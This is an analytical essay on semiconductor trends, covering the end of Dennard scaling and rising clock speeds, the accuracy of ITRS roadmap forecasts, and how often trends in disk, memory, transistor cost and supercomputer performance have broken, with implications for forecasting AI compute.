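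Leakage rises roughly tenfold for every 100 millivolts that the threshold voltage falls, according to the National Research Council. Thresholds were once around 800 millivolts. Lowering them to 400 multiplied leakage by 10,000, but it had been so small that the increase hardly mattered. Going from 400 to 200 multiplies it by another 100. On the Council's figures, 100 million transistors, each a micrometer wide, would leak about a millionth of an ampere at 800 millivolts, one ampere at 200, and ten amperes at 100. Each new generation also doubled the number of transistors.

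Leakage began to affect total chip power noticeably in the 90-nanometer generation, which went into production in 2003. From then on, designers chose the threshold voltage by weighing leakage against speed. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, explains that total power is lowest when leakage is about 30% of switching power. Much of the leakage in fast chips was therefore deliberate.

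Designers could have held the threshold constant and kept lowering the supply voltage, but they would have lost the gain in speed. If the threshold stays at 0.4 V while the supply falls from 1.4 V to 1.0 V, the gap between the two shrinks from 1.0 V to 0.6 V, and its square falls by almost two-thirds instead of by half. Step 3 above then shows that the smaller transistor switches no faster than the old one.

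Chilling the chip would reduce leakage, but the National Research Council found that for most systems the cost of refrigeration far outweighs the benefit. It also saw little hope in exotic materials such as nanotubes or graphene. Transistors made from them generally still work by raising and lowering an energy barrier, so heat pushes electrons over it in the same way.

Current also leaked through the insulator under the gate. *The High-k Solution* (Bohr, Chau and colleagues, 2007), by engineers at Intel, describes how this insulator thinned from about 100 nanometers to 1.2, or five atoms. At that thickness electrons can tunnel, which means they pass through a barrier without the energy normally needed to cross it. Tunneling current became noticeable in chips made in 2001 and was about 100 times as strong two years later, so Intel stopped thinning the insulator.

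Chip makers solved this problem with a better insulator. They had been looking for one since the 1990s, and in 2007 Intel began mass production with a material based on hafnium. A thicker layer of it lets through as much of the gate's electric field as a much thinner layer of the old material. Transistors could keep shrinking, but the new insulator did not reduce the number of electrons crossing the barrier inside the transistor, so clock speeds did not start rising again.

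### How clock speeds outran the scaling rule

Chip makers never followed Dennard's rule exactly. They held the supply voltage at 5 V from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s so that new chips would work with existing systems. The voltage then fell, but estimates of how fast differ. Horowitz and colleagues estimate that it fell roughly in proportion to transistor size until the 130-nanometer generation. *CPU DB*, a Stanford paper with data on 790 processors, found that it fell only in proportion to the square root of transistor size.

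Clock speeds roughly doubled each generation, although smaller transistors accounted for only 1.4×. The rest came mainly from pipelining, which divides the work on each instruction into stages, as on an assembly line. Shorter stages allow a faster clock. Intel's 80386, from 1985, had two stages, and the last Pentium 4 designs had more than 30. A clock cycle shrank from 60–90 times the switching delay of a basic logic circuit in the late 1980s to 12–25 times that delay in 2003–2004. Without these design changes, clock speeds would have reached only about 500 MHz by around 2012, according to *CPU DB*.

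All this made chips hotter. Power per unit of area rose more than 32-fold between 1985 and 2005, and by the early 2000s the fastest chips were close to the limit of air cooling. When voltage stopped falling, they could hardly run any hotter. Shortening the pipeline stages further would have raised power without making programs much faster.

Intel changed its plans within a year. In May 2004 it canceled its next generation of single-core desktop and server chips and brought forward dual-core chips, as Burt (2004) reported in *Intels Dual-Core Chips Bump Next-Gen Pentium 4, Xeon*. In October it canceled a 4 GHz Pentium 4 that it had already delayed. Intel gave no specific reason, but Semiconductor Digest (2004) reported that an analyst blamed power and heat. Even then, The Register (2004) expected Intel to pass 4 GHz in 2006. But Gropp, in *Moore's Law and Dennard Scaling*, puts the practical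 ceiling since 2006 at around 4 GHz, although the industry's 2006 roadmap implied 20 GHz by 2012.

Desktop chips have since exceeded that limit, but slowly. The 5.5 GHz in the leaked Intel specifications is 45% above the Pentium 4's 3.8 GHz, an average gain of less than 2% a year. Even this overstates the gain, because 5.5 GHz is a "boost" speed, which a chip often reaches only while most of its cores are idle. Server chips generally run slower than desktop chips because they divide their power among more cores.

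### More cores instead of faster ones

Transistor counts kept rising. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and the two-core chips that Bohr and colleagues described in 2007 had more than 400 million, a doubling about every two years. Designers now had to find another use for the extra transistors.

Using more transistors to build a single, more elaborate core brought diminishing returns. By a rule of thumb called Pollack's rule, doubling the transistors in a core makes it only 40% to 50% faster. A more elaborate core also wastes energy. The National Research Council reports that the Pentium 4 would be about six times as fast as the i486, a much simpler Intel chip from 1989, if both were made with the same manufacturing technology. But it would use 23 times as much power, or about four times as much energy per instruction.

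Several slower cores can do more work than one fast core for the same power. *High Performance Processors in a Power Limited World*, by Naffziger, an engineer at the chip maker AMD, compares one core with two that run at 85% of its voltage and frequency, and puts the pair at 1.7 times the performance for the same power. That figure is slightly high, because switching power is proportional to frequency times voltage squared, so the two cores would use 2 × 0.85³, or 1.23, times as much of it. To match the single core's power, they would have to run at 79% of its voltage and frequency, which would give 1.6 times the performance. If the voltage is already as low as it can go, the designer has to halve the frequency instead, which cancels the benefit of the second core.

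The gain is available only to programs that can divide their work. Suppose that a fraction $s$ of a program has to run one step after another, because each step needs the result of the previous one. On $N$ equally fast cores, the speedup is

$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/N}.$$

Amdahl's law limits how much extra cores can speed up a program when a fraction $s$ of its work cannot be divided among them. If none of the work can be divided, extra cores do not speed up the program at all. Naffziger considers 10% a typical value for $s$. At that value, eight cores make the program 4.7 times as fast as one core does, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast.

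Before the break, the speed of a single processor rose by more than 50% a year for 16 years, so any program became eight times as fast in about five years without a programmer changing it. Afterwards, programmers often had to redesign software to get similar gains. Single cores have continued to improve, but more slowly, and benchmark scores exaggerate the improvement. *CPU DB* describes one test in which better compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, raised scores 18-fold on unchanged hardware.

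Core counts have grown much faster than clock speeds. The leaked Intel desktop chips have 22 to 28 cores. Khullar (2026) reports in *Intel Nova Lake leak points to Core Ultra Series 400 branding* that a 52-core version may follow in late 2027.

Specialized chips save even more energy by leaving out circuits that their one task does not need. The National Research Council compared chips made with similar manufacturing technology and found that those built for a single task were about a thousand times as energy-efficient as general-purpose processors. Designing one cost $20 million to $50 million at the time, so it was worthwhile only if the market was large.

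The end of rising clock speeds hurt AI much less than it hurt ordinary software, because training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and thousands of small cores can share each multiplication. The steps of a training run still have to happen in order, but each step contains an enormous amount of work that can be divided among cores. A forecaster who had used clock speed to predict AI compute would have been far too pessimistic after 2004.

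### A trend that depended on several others

The steady rise in clock speed depended on transistor size, insulator thickness and two voltages all falling together, while designers shortened the work in each cycle and customers accepted hotter chips. For a time, progress on one of these could make up for trouble with another. For example, chips still had room to run hotter, so clock speeds kept rising while the supply voltage was stuck at 5 V. This helps to explain why the trend stayed so regular and then ended so suddenly. The end was hard to foresee from clock speeds alone, but a chart of power per chip would have shown power approaching the limit of air cooling.

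A list of approaching limits would not have been enough to predict that clock speeds would stop rising. An engineer in 2000 could have listed both the thinning insulator and the leakage through switched-off transistors. A new material solved the insulator problem within a decade, because the limit was specific to the old material. But leakage has held clock speeds back for more than twenty years, because it comes from the way heat affects any transistor that works by an energy barrier.

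A forecaster using only past data would have found even the break itself hard to recognize. Applied to the 25 years of growth up to 2004, the random-walk method that Farmer and Lafond tested gives a median forecast of 14 GHz for 2009, with a 95% range from about 3.6 to 58 GHz. The range assumes the volatility that their fitted line implies for a trend this fast, which is a rough guess because they fitted the line to costs, not clock speeds. A chip still running at the 3.8 GHz of 2004 would have been just inside that range. Five years into the plateau, a forecaster relying on the error bars alone could therefore still have attributed it to chance. One who knew that the voltage had stopped falling had good reason to expect the plateau from the start.

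## How well have industry experts predicted chip progress?

The chip industry's own forecasters knew that voltages were falling more slowly than planned, but they still expected clock speeds to keep rising. Their forecasts began in 1992 as a 15-year roadmap from the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group. Trade groups from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998, and the roadmap became the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS), with a full edition in odd-numbered years and updated tables in even-numbered ones. For the 2001 edition, 839 experts from chip makers, suppliers, universities and research institutes volunteered their time. Few hardware forecasts have drawn on so much inside knowledge, so the roadmap is a good test of how much such knowledge helps prediction.

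### Twenty gigahertz by 2012

The 2005 ITRS gives an expected clock speed for every year up to 2020, including 20.1 GHz for 2012 and 73 GHz for 2020. Kogge and Resnick (2013), in *Yearly Update*, compared successive editions with real processors and put the actual ceiling at about 3 GHz from 2004 on. The table uses Gropp's figure of around 4 GHz because it makes the roadmap's error smaller.

| Edition | Years ahead | Average yearly growth expected up to 2012 | Clock speed expected in 2012 | Multiple of the actual 4 GHz |
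|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 11 | 23% | 16.3 GHz | 4.1 |
| 2005 | 7 | 21% | 20.1 GHz | 5.0 |
| 2007 | 5 | 8% | 6.8 GHz | 1.7 |

The figures for the 2001 edition come from *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002), a set of slides by the chair of that edition's chip design group. The slides give values for 2010 and 2013, so the 2012 value is an interpolation.

The 2001 forecast was accurate for a few years. Its clock speed for 2004 was 4.0 GHz, and Intel's fastest desktop chip reached 3.8 GHz late that year. An error of 5% three years ahead is excellent for a quantity that was expected to grow by a third each year. But the figure for 2010 in the same table was 11.5 GHz, nearly three times the actual speed.

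The 2005 forecast was wrong from its first year. It gave 5.2 GHz for 2005, but *Clock Distribution in Microprocessors* (Young, 2005) reports that chips ran at 3.8 GHz. On a logarithmic scale, that gap makes up about a fifth of the error for 2012, and the rest comes from the forecast's growth rate.

Intel canceled its 4 GHz Pentium 4 in October 2004. *Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005) reported that the following July, Bob Doering of Texas Instruments, a member of the roadmap committee, called the 2005 proposal "significantly more aggressive than previous versions" on several measures of scaling. The roadmap's expected clock speed for 2010 rose from 11.5 GHz in the 2001 edition to 15.1 GHz.

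One working group projected that the time transistors take to switch would shrink by 14.7% a year. To get the clock speed, the contributors assumed that one cycle would last as long as 12 inverters, the simplest logic circuits, take to switch one after another. When the delay shrinks by 14.7%, 1/0.853 = 1.172 times as many cycles fit into a second, so clock speed grows by 17.2% a year. This calculation does not include power. Kogge and Resnick conclude that the projections were right about the transistors but left out the limits on the chip as a whole.

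The 2005 edition does have a table for power, but it does not fit the one for clock speed. Between 2005 and 2012, the contributors expected the number of transistors on a high-performance chip to quadruple, the clock speed to rise 3.9-fold and the voltage to fall from 1.1 V to 0.9 V. They expected the finest wiring to shrink to 40% of its earlier size. If the capacitance of each transistor shrinks in the same proportion, switching power changes by

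$$4 \times 0.4 \times \left(\frac{0.9}{1.1}\right)^2 \times 3.9 \approx 4.2.$$

In the power table, the allowed power rises by only 19%, from 167 to 198 watts. Designers could have closed part of the gap by leaving more of the chip idle, but the full gap was a factor of about 3.5.

The 2007 ITRS cut the expected growth in clock speed from 17% to 8% a year because, according to a footnote, clock speeds had recently been slowing and designers would have to keep each chip below about 200 watts. This lowered the forecast for 2012 by two-thirds, to 6.8 GHz. That was still too high, and in 2012 the contributors cut the growth rate again, to 4.3%. Kogge and Resnick thought the new estimate realistic, at least for 2012 itself. Because the contributors made each correction too small, they took eight years after Intel's cancellation to reach that estimate.

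### Slipping dates for voltage and transistor size

The forecasts for supply voltage slipped before those for clock speed. In 2001 the contributors expected high-performance chips to run at 0.5 V by 2013. In 2005 they expected this only after 2018, and in 2007 only after 2022, so the expected date moved back by at least nine years over six years. By 2005 they had accepted that voltages would stay high but had not adjusted the clock speed table to match.

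The forecasts of gate length, the distance the current has to cross beneath the gate, were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The 1999 edition forecast 65 nanometers for 2005, according to a table in Kahng's slides, but the 2005 edition lists 32 nanometers for that year, mainly because manufacturers had found a way to trim the gate after printing it.

The 2001, 2005 and 2007 editions then all projected 13 nanometers for 2013. Despite this agreement, the projections soon slipped by three years and later by five, as Gropp's chart of successive editions shows. Gropp gives a gate length of 18.4 nanometers for 2014, about what the 2005 edition projected for 2010. That edition projected 11 nanometers for 2014. The organization's forecasts of gate length were therefore first too pessimistic by a factor of two and then too optimistic by a factor of 1.7.

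### Did the experts see the break coming?

The contributors to the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors knew that leakage was an obstacle. Dennard and colleagues had reported in 1974 that leakage would not scale, and the roadmap's 2001 edition lists it first among near-term challenges. The contributors colored a table cell red when nobody knew how to manufacture what it specified, and they called a solid block of red cells the "Red Brick Wall". In 1999 they warned that this wall could block further scaling by 2005, and in 2001 they moved that date up to 2003.

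The predicted date of the wall was about right. Leakage began to affect total chip power noticeably in the generation that went into production in 2003, and clock speeds stopped rising a year later, although the 2001 table showed them rising until 2016. Transistors kept shrinking, which the contributors had feared the wall would prevent.

The warnings had little effect on the numbers. To keep transistors getting faster, the 2001 contributors accepted a 100-fold increase in leakage by 2007, to one microampere per micrometer of transistor width, and a 700-fold increase by 2013. At the 2007 level, 100 million transistors, each a micrometer wide, would leak 100 amperes, or 70 watts at the planned 0.7 V, before the chip does any work. Kahng's slides mention some remedies, such as using the fast, leaky transistors only where speed matters most.

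Kahng's group did foresee part of the slowdown, which extrapolating the trend would not have shown. About half of the growth in clock speed had come from designs that did less work per cycle. Kahng explained that this source was running out because a cycle shorter than about 14 to 16 inverter delays was impractical. The group therefore lowered its forecast to a doubling about every three years until 2010.

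The contributors had less excuse for missing the part of the slowdown caused by power, because the same slides show that voltage was falling by only 15% per generation instead of 30%, and that power management would have to improve 25-fold by 2016. From 2001 on, the roadmap listed several reasons why clock speeds could not keep doubling each generation, but the contributors did not add a limit on total chip power until 2007, three years after heat had ended the trend. Their scenarios also did not include a plateau. One that assumed no innovation beyond shorter gates still had clock speeds doubling every six years after 2005, or growing 12% a year.

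### Were the figures predictions at all?

A contributor to the roadmap might answer that its numbers were targets. The 2007 edition describes the roadmap as "not so much a forecasting exercise" as a guide to where research should focus. It was meant to identify what the industry would have to achieve to stay on Moore's law. The contributors add that red figures are only warnings, and that treating every number as certain to come true would be "a serious mistake".

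This is a fair point about the red cells, but it doesn't apply to the whole document. The foreword to the 2001 edition says it "predicts the main trends" over 15 years, and both editions describe their contents as a "best current estimate". The 2007 edition also accepts that people may use the targets to guide forecasts where manufacturing methods are known. The 5.2 GHz listed for 2005 can hardly have been a target, since the edition listing it came out that year.

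It seems more accurate to call the figures forecasts with a deliberate upward bias. Kahng lists "requirement" versus "prediction" among the tensions in the process. The 2001 edition explains that the committee resolved this tension by using the headline tables to provide a "top-down business incentive" that balances the working groups' tendency to become conservative. The distinction matters little to a forecaster, because anyone who built an AI timeline on the 2005 clock-speed forecasts would have assumed speeds five times too high by 2012, whether the engineers were mistaken or ambitious.

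The roadmap was also partly a self-fulfilling prophecy, according to its 2007 edition, because companies measured themselves against it. A company that fell behind on transistor size could spend more on research, but the targets could not have the same effect on clock speed once every company had run into the same limit on heat.

### Limits that engineers got past

Experts have also been too pessimistic, especially about how small transistors could become. The National Academies' *Future Directions for Low Power Electronics* reports a mid-1990s estimate that the channel of a conventional transistor, the path current takes through it, could be no shorter than about 100 nanometers. The 2001 ITRS already lists gates 65 nanometers long for that year.

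The physics behind the estimate was sound, but it assumed a gate insulator 3 nanometers thick and a channel with a uniform chemical makeup. Engineers could change both, and Intel thinned the insulator to less than 1.5 nanometers before switching to the hafnium-based material. Slides by Rusu show that the new gate design cut leakage through the insulator more than 25-fold in one of a chip's two transistor types and 1,000-fold in the other.

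The roadmap's best forecast was that chips would need a new insulator. The 2001 contributors expected mobile chips to need it by about 2005, and Kahng's slides put its use in the fastest chips at 2007 or later. Intel began mass-producing chips with the new insulator in 2007. The contributors got the obstacle, the solution and the approximate date right, probably because laboratories had been testing candidate materials since the 1990s.

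They did much worse on the pace of shrinking. In the 1994 roadmap, they expected features to shrink by 30% every three years, but manufacturers did it every two. In 1999 the contributors expected memory chips to have a half-pitch (half the distance from one wire to the next) of 100 nanometers in 2005. The 2005 edition lists 80 nanometers, which fits 56% more into the same area.

Each time, the contributors still forecast a slowdown but moved it to a later date. In 2001 they expected memory chips to return to the three-year pace after 2001 and processors after 2004. Kahng, summarizing the 2001 forecast for memory, added "so we have said before". In 2005 they expected memory chips to return to that pace after 2004 and processors after 2010.

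Chip progress did eventually slow markedly, at least at Intel. The company had planned its 10-nanometer process for about 2016 but did not reach volume production until 2019, five years after the previous generation. Someone who had expected slower progress since 1994 would have been wrong about Intel for two decades before this slowdown.

Other observers mistook the end of rising clock speeds for the end of Moore's law. Berkeley Lab (2009) reported that a team of its computer scientists considered the rumors of the law's death "greatly exaggerated". *The Gargini Roadmap for Semiconductors* (McLellan, 2017) reports that Paolo Gargini, who chaired the ITRS for many years, was still arguing against the same confusion eight years later, on the grounds that transistor counts had kept growing and only Dennard scaling had ended. Gargini had an obvious interest in this view, but performance data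 support it. Kogge and Resnick found that the ten fastest supercomputers improved by an average of about 1.8× a year over a period spanning 2004, because their builders added cores when clock speeds stopped rising that year. An engineer who correctly predicted the plateau but concluded that computers would stop getting faster would have made a larger mistake than the roadmap did.

### Replacements that came late

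Experts expected old methods to be replaced sooner than they were, both because the old methods lasted longer and because the new ones arrived later than predicted. These errors are connected because manufacturers need to keep improving the old method until the new one is ready, and they have little reason to adopt an expensive replacement while those improvements continue.

Lithography, the printing of circuit patterns with light, is the clearest case. In 2001 the contributors expected conventional optical lithography to last until the 65-nanometer generation, due in 2007, and wrote that its successor was approaching. Manufacturers kept using the old method for another decade, with increasingly elaborate techniques. The successor, extreme-ultraviolet lithography, uses light of a much shorter wavelength and entered mass production only around 2019.

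The contributors also expected a new transistor shape to reach production by about 2007. One candidate was the FinFET, in which the gate wraps around three sides of the channel. Intel first sold chips with FinFETs in 2012. The 2005 edition predicted that manufacturers would move to silicon wafers 450 millimeters across in 2012, but they still use 300-millimeter ones.

Gargini's rule of thumb is that a new idea needs about ten years in university and industrial laboratories, then about five more before manufacturers can produce it in volume. Spending more on people and equipment hardly shortens the wait.

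Experts seem to forecast well when they only need to know what already works in a laboratory and how long the remaining steps to production usually take, without extrapolating a trend or guessing how a research problem will turn out. McLellan describes a course, held around the end of 2015, at which academics presented new kinds of transistor that might replace the existing ones. Two engineers from industry then explained that none of these would be ready for volume production before about 2025, so chips of the 5-nanometer generation would still have FinFETs and copper wiring. The engineers were right about those chips, which went into mass production in 2020.

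Predicting whether anyone will find a way around an obstacle is much harder than predicting the obstacle itself. In 2001 the roadmap's contributors were right to worry about both kinds of leakage, and roughly right about when each would start to matter. They also assumed in their tables that chips would keep getting faster despite both, but engineers found a way around only one.

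## Which hardware trends have broken, and how often does it happen?

Most hardware trends that have broken since 2000 kept improving, but at less than half their old rate. Clock speeds are unusual because they stopped rising almost completely. The table compares the earlier and later rates of nine long-running trends. The ratio is the later yearly change in the logarithm divided by the earlier one, so a ratio of 0.5 means each tenfold improvement takes twice as long as before.

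| Trend and years covered | Earlier yearly change | Later yearly change | Ratio | Date and main cause of the change | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-disk price per gigabyte, 1981–2022 | −37% (2000–2010) | −14% | 0.32 | 2010: old recording method near its limit, replacement late | 1.4 cents (2022) |
| Hard-disk density, 2006–2025 | +28% | +10% | 0.39 | 2011: same cause | 3.6 terabytes per platter (2025) |
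| DRAM price per gigabyte, about 1970–2020 | −36% | −15% | 0.37 | About 2010: memory cells hard to shrink | Rising since late 2025 because of a shortage |
| SRAM cell area, 2011–2025 | −20% | −6% | 0.28 | 2018: tiny transistors too uneven | 0.0175 square micrometers (2025) |
| Cost per transistor, 1968–2023 | −39% | About 0 (disputed) | About 0 | About 2011: more expensive wafers | About flat (2023) |
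| Operations per unit of energy, 1946–2015 | +56% | +30% | 0.60 | About 2000: voltage falling more slowly | +30% to +40% a year for AI chips |
| Speed of the top supercomputer, 1993–2025 | +94% | +38% | 0.48 | 2013: limits on power and budgets | 1.81 billion billion operations a second (2025) |
| Transistors per chip, 1971–2026 | +40% | +42% | 1.1 | No break | 336 billion (2026) |
| Price-performance of GPUs and AI chips, 2006–2026 | +32% | +49% | 1.4 | No lasting break | +49% a year since 2023 |

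### A price trend that sped up before it slowed down

Hard disks store data as magnetized spots on spinning platters. Boing Boing (2011) lists the price of a gigabyte of disk space as $300,000 in 1981, $10,000 in 1990, $10 in 2000 and 10 cents in 2010. The price therefore fell by 31% a year in the 1980s, 50% a year in the 1990s and 37% a year in the 2000s. The decline sped up in the 1990s partly because better read heads could detect smaller spots. The density chart in Grochowski (2003) marks one of them, the giant magnetoresistive head.

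After 2010 the decline slowed much more. The cloud-storage company Backblaze paid 11.4 cents per gigabyte in 2009 and 1.44 cents in November 2022, according to Backblaze's *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte* (2022). That is an eightfold fall in almost 14 years, or 14% a year. (Backblaze gives the decline as 0.52% a month, but this is the total percentage divided by the number of months. The compound rate is 1.2% a month.)

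Someone who had extrapolated the previous decade's rate at the start of each new decade would have made a large error every time, and not always in the same direction:

| Date of forecast | Data used | Forecast price ten years later | Actual price | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1981–1990 | $228 | $10 | 23 times too high |
| 2000 | 1990–2000 | 1 cent | 10 cents | 10 times too low |
| 2010 | 2000–2010 | 0.1 cents | About 2.2 cents | 22 times too low |

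The last price is interpolated between Backblaze's figures for 2017 and 2022. All three errors are within the 95% range that Farmer and Lafond's method would give for a disk forecast based on ten years of data, because that range extends a factor of about 70 in each direction. The error bars would have been right, but too wide to help much in planning a data center.

David Rosenthal, a specialist in long-term data storage, shows that the slowdown started in 2010 (Rosenthal, 2017). Many people blamed it on floods in Thailand, but those shut down disk factories only in late 2011. A better explanation is that the replacement for the existing recording method arrived late. The replacement, heat-assisted recording, warms each spot with a laser so that the drive can write on material that stores data reliably in smaller spots. The disk maker Seagate's 2008 roadmap showed this method taking over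 from about 2009, but five years later no company had shipped it (Rosenthal, 2013). Seagate began selling it in volume only in 2024.

The apparent size of the break depends on which earlier rate one extrapolates. Rosenthal wrote in 2014 that disk space already cost more than seven times what it would have cost on the old trend, and that by 2020 it would cost 130 to 300 times as much if the price fell by 10% to 20% a year. These multiples imply that the old trend was a fall of about 50% a year, but Rosenthal (2016) gives the rate before 2010 as only 30% to 40%. Starting from 10 cents in 2010, the actual 2020 price was about 220 times the forecast if one assumes the price halved every year, and 16 times the forecast if one assumes it fell by 35% a year. Both are serious breaks, but a budget based on the faster rate would be wrong by much more.

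### Did the disk price stay inside its error bars?

Farmer and Lafond's original data include a hard-disk series, which makes it possible to test their method on years they did not use. Its 20 yearly prices imply a median fall of 330-fold over the next ten years, with a 95% range from about 10-fold to 11,000-fold. (The range includes their correction for autocorrelation and allows for the uncertainty in the estimated volatility.)

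Farmer and Lafond's table gives the length of the series but not its last year. The prices are in 2005 dollars, according to Baselight's *Cost Of Different Technologies*, which suggests that the series ends in 2005 or soon afterwards. The end year turns out to matter:

- If the series ends in 2005, the starting price is about 68 cents per gigabyte, interpolated from Boing Boing's list. AI Impacts (2015), a page by a group that collects data for AI forecasting, puts the 2015 price at about 3 cents. After adjusting for inflation, that is a 28-fold fall, which is comfortably inside the range.
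- If it ends in 2007, the starting price is about 32 cents, and Backblaze paid 3.3 cents in 2017. The inflation-adjusted fall is 11-fold, just inside the range.
- Starting the same forecast in 2009, at Backblaze's price of 11.4 cents, gives a fall of only about fivefold by 2019. This is outside the range.

So the forecast probably passed, but only narrowly if the series ends in 2007, and the price data are too rough to settle such a close case. For 2009, Backblaze's figure is 11.4 cents per gigabyte, while *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009) puts a typical 500-gigabyte drive at about $100, or 20 cents per gigabyte. The sources also mix retail prices with those paid by a company that buys thousands of drives at a time.

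Passing the test is weak evidence that the forecast was useful in practice. The price of disk space fell 11-fold instead of 330-fold, so it was 30 times the median forecast. Over ten years, a 330-fold fall is 44% a year and an 11-fold fall is 22%. The trend's logarithmic rate had dropped by almost 60%, and the method still would not have rejected the hypothesis that nothing had changed.

### An expert forecast of the same trend

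Mark Kryder, a former chief technology officer of Seagate, and Chang Soo Kim, a doctoral student, made a more specific forecast in *After Hard Drives* (2009). They assumed that disk density would keep growing by about 40% a year, and forecast that a drive with two 2.5-inch platters would hold about 40 terabytes and cost about $40 in 2020. A contemporary news report, *What Comes After Hard Drives?*, gives the capacity as "more than 14 TB" for the same price. Starting from a 500-gigabyte drive in 2009, the stated growth rate would give 20 terabytes in 2020, so neither figure follows from it.

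By 2014, progress was far behind all of these figures. The Register reported that 2.5-inch drives held 500 to 667 gigabytes per platter, so a two-platter drive held at most 1.3 terabytes. In 2020 the largest two-platter drives of this size held 2 terabytes, so the forecast was too high by a factor of 7 to 20, depending on the version. Kryder and Kim also expected a price of 0.1 cents per gigabyte, about a twentieth of what Backblaze was paying for larger drives.

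The growth rate they forecast was already optimistic at the time. According to CDRinfo's *Hard Drive Densities To Double by 2016*, density rose from 180 to 625 gigabits per square inch in the five years to 2011, which is 28% a year. The article's forecast of a doubling by 2016 implies only 15% a year, so at least some analysts had noticed the slowdown within a year or so.

Kryder and Kim did much better on the question they set out to answer, whether any other kind of memory would replace disks. They compared 13 candidates and correctly concluded that disks would probably still be the cheapest per terabyte in 2020. They also expected flash memory, which stores data as electric charge on a chip, to reach a technical limit before 2020, because printing methods restrict how small the cells can be. The cells did stop shrinking, but manufacturers had begun stacking them in layers by 2013, and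 flash kept getting cheaper. A forecaster can badly misjudge the pace of progress and still pick the right winner if the error affects all the candidates equally.

### Memory, transistor costs and supercomputers

The price of DRAM, a computer's main working memory, fell tenfold about every five years until 2010. The decline then slowed to a pace at which a tenfold drop would take about 14 years. These figures come from John McCallum's price record, which goes back to 1957 and which Stanford's *Memory Prices* extends. Each DRAM cell stores its bit as charge in a capacitor, and shrinking the capacitor makes it harder to store enough charge to read reliably. The record uses the cheapest retail listing, which can differ from what large buyers pay under contract, and doesn't adjust for inflation.

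SRAM is the fast memory built into processors. A standard SRAM cell has six transistors that need to be closely matched, and small random differences between them matter more as the transistors shrink. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC reduced the area of its cell from 0.127 square micrometers in the 28-nanometer generation, which went into production in 2011, to 0.027 in the 7-nanometer generation in 2018. Over the next seven years, the area fell only to 0.0175. The cell did not shrink between TSMC's 5-nanometer process and its main 3-nanometer one, although other circuits did. It shrank again in 2025 with a new transistor design, so a forecaster who had said in 2023 that SRAM cells had stopped shrinking for good would also have been wrong.

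The cost of a transistor is the cost of a finished silicon wafer divided by the number of transistors on it. For decades, wafers became only slightly more expensive with each generation, while the number of transistors on them doubled. CSET's primer on AI chips estimates that a wafer cost about $2,900 in the 28-nanometer generation and $17,000 in the 5-nanometer one, so a manufacturer had to fit almost six times as many transistors on each wafer to keep the cost per transistor constant. Milind Shah of Google told a chip conference in 2023 that the cost per transistor had been flat since the 28-nanometer generation. Intel has disputed this kind of claim, reporting that its own cost per transistor kept falling after 2011. Part of the disagreement is about whose costs count, because a customer pays the manufacturer's profit margin, while Intel was describing its own expenses. Even by Intel's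 account, the cost per transistor no longer falls by 39% a year, as it once did.

The TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers on the same test since 1993. The leading machine's speed grew 94% a year until 2013 and has grown 38% a year since. The slowdown came nine years after clock speeds stopped rising, because builders had first compensated by adding processors, which required more electricity and money. China's Tianhe-2, the leader in 2013, used 18 megawatts, and El Capitan, an American machine that led the list in late 2025, used 30. El Capitan is 53 times as fast but uses only 1.7 times as much power, so efficiency must have improved 32-fold, or about 32% a year. Since 2013, the leading machine's speed has therefore grown only slightly faster than energy efficiency.

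Companies building AI supercomputers did not accept the same limits. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of leading AI supercomputers has grown about 2.5× a year since 2019. Most of these machines do not appear on the TOP500 list, so a forecaster relying on it would have seen a slowdown while the world's largest machines were growing faster than ever.

### Two trends without a break

Transistor counts have doubled about every two years since 1971. The last column of the table shows Nvidia's Rubin chip from 2026, which has 336 billion transistors. But manufacturers have also been making chips larger. An Intel dual-core chip from 2007 had 410 million transistors on 107 square millimeters, and Nvidia's H100 from 2022 had 80 billion on 814 square millimeters. From the first chip to the second, the number of transistors doubled every 2.0 years, but the number per square millimeter doubled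 only every 3.2 years. A single piece of silicon cannot get much larger than the H100 because the printing equipment exposes a limited area at a time, so Rubin joins two large pieces in one package. Counting only one of those pieces halves Rubin's figure, but the doubling time since 2007 is still only about 2.2 years.

The price-performance of AI chips has the weakest record of all. Epoch AI found that the computation a dollar bought on GPUs grew by about 32% a year between 2006 and 2021, measured chip by chip. Its market-wide estimate since 2023 is 49% a year, with a confidence interval that excludes the older rate, so progress may have accelerated. However, the first series includes many graphics cards for gamers, while the second covers only chips sold for AI. Three years is also too short a period to establish a lasting change, especially because growth was so uneven.

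### Estimating how often trends break

Suppose a trend counts as broken if its logarithmic rate of change falls below half its earlier value or rises above twice that value, and stays there for at least five years. By this rule, six of the nine trends in the table have broken: the two for disks, the two for memory, cost per transistor and the top supercomputer. The nine records together cover about 350 years, or 35 trend-decades, so the frequency is 6/35, or about 0.17 breaks per trend per decade.

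Different rules give very different answers:

| Counting rule | Breaks | Trend-decades | Breaks per trend per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate halves or doubles | 6 | 35 | 0.17 |
| Same rule, years since 2000 only | 6 | 18 | 0.33 |
| Rate falls to two-thirds or less, or rises to 1.5 times or more | 9 | 35 | 0.26 |
| Rate falls below a tenth of its earlier value | 1 | 35 | 0.03 |

The third rule adds the slowdown in energy efficiency and two changes in disk prices, an acceleration around 1990 and a slowdown around 2000. Under the strictest rule, only cost per transistor counts, and only if Google's figures are right. Clock speed would also qualify if the table included it.

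Small choices of metric can also change the count. The top supercomputer just meets the first rule, with a ratio of 0.48. Kogge and Resnick's rate of 1.8× a year for the ten fastest machines is a reasonable alternative for the earlier rate, but using it raises the ratio to 0.54 and removes the break from the count. Replacing transistors per chip with transistors per square millimeter would add a break under the third rule.

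If breaks occurred independently at a constant rate, a trend would have a 16% chance of at least one break in ten years at a rate of 0.17 per decade, and a 28% chance at 0.33 per decade. Roughly 15% to 30% per decade seems a fair estimate of the chance of a large, lasting change in a hardware trend, but there are good reasons not to rely on it heavily.

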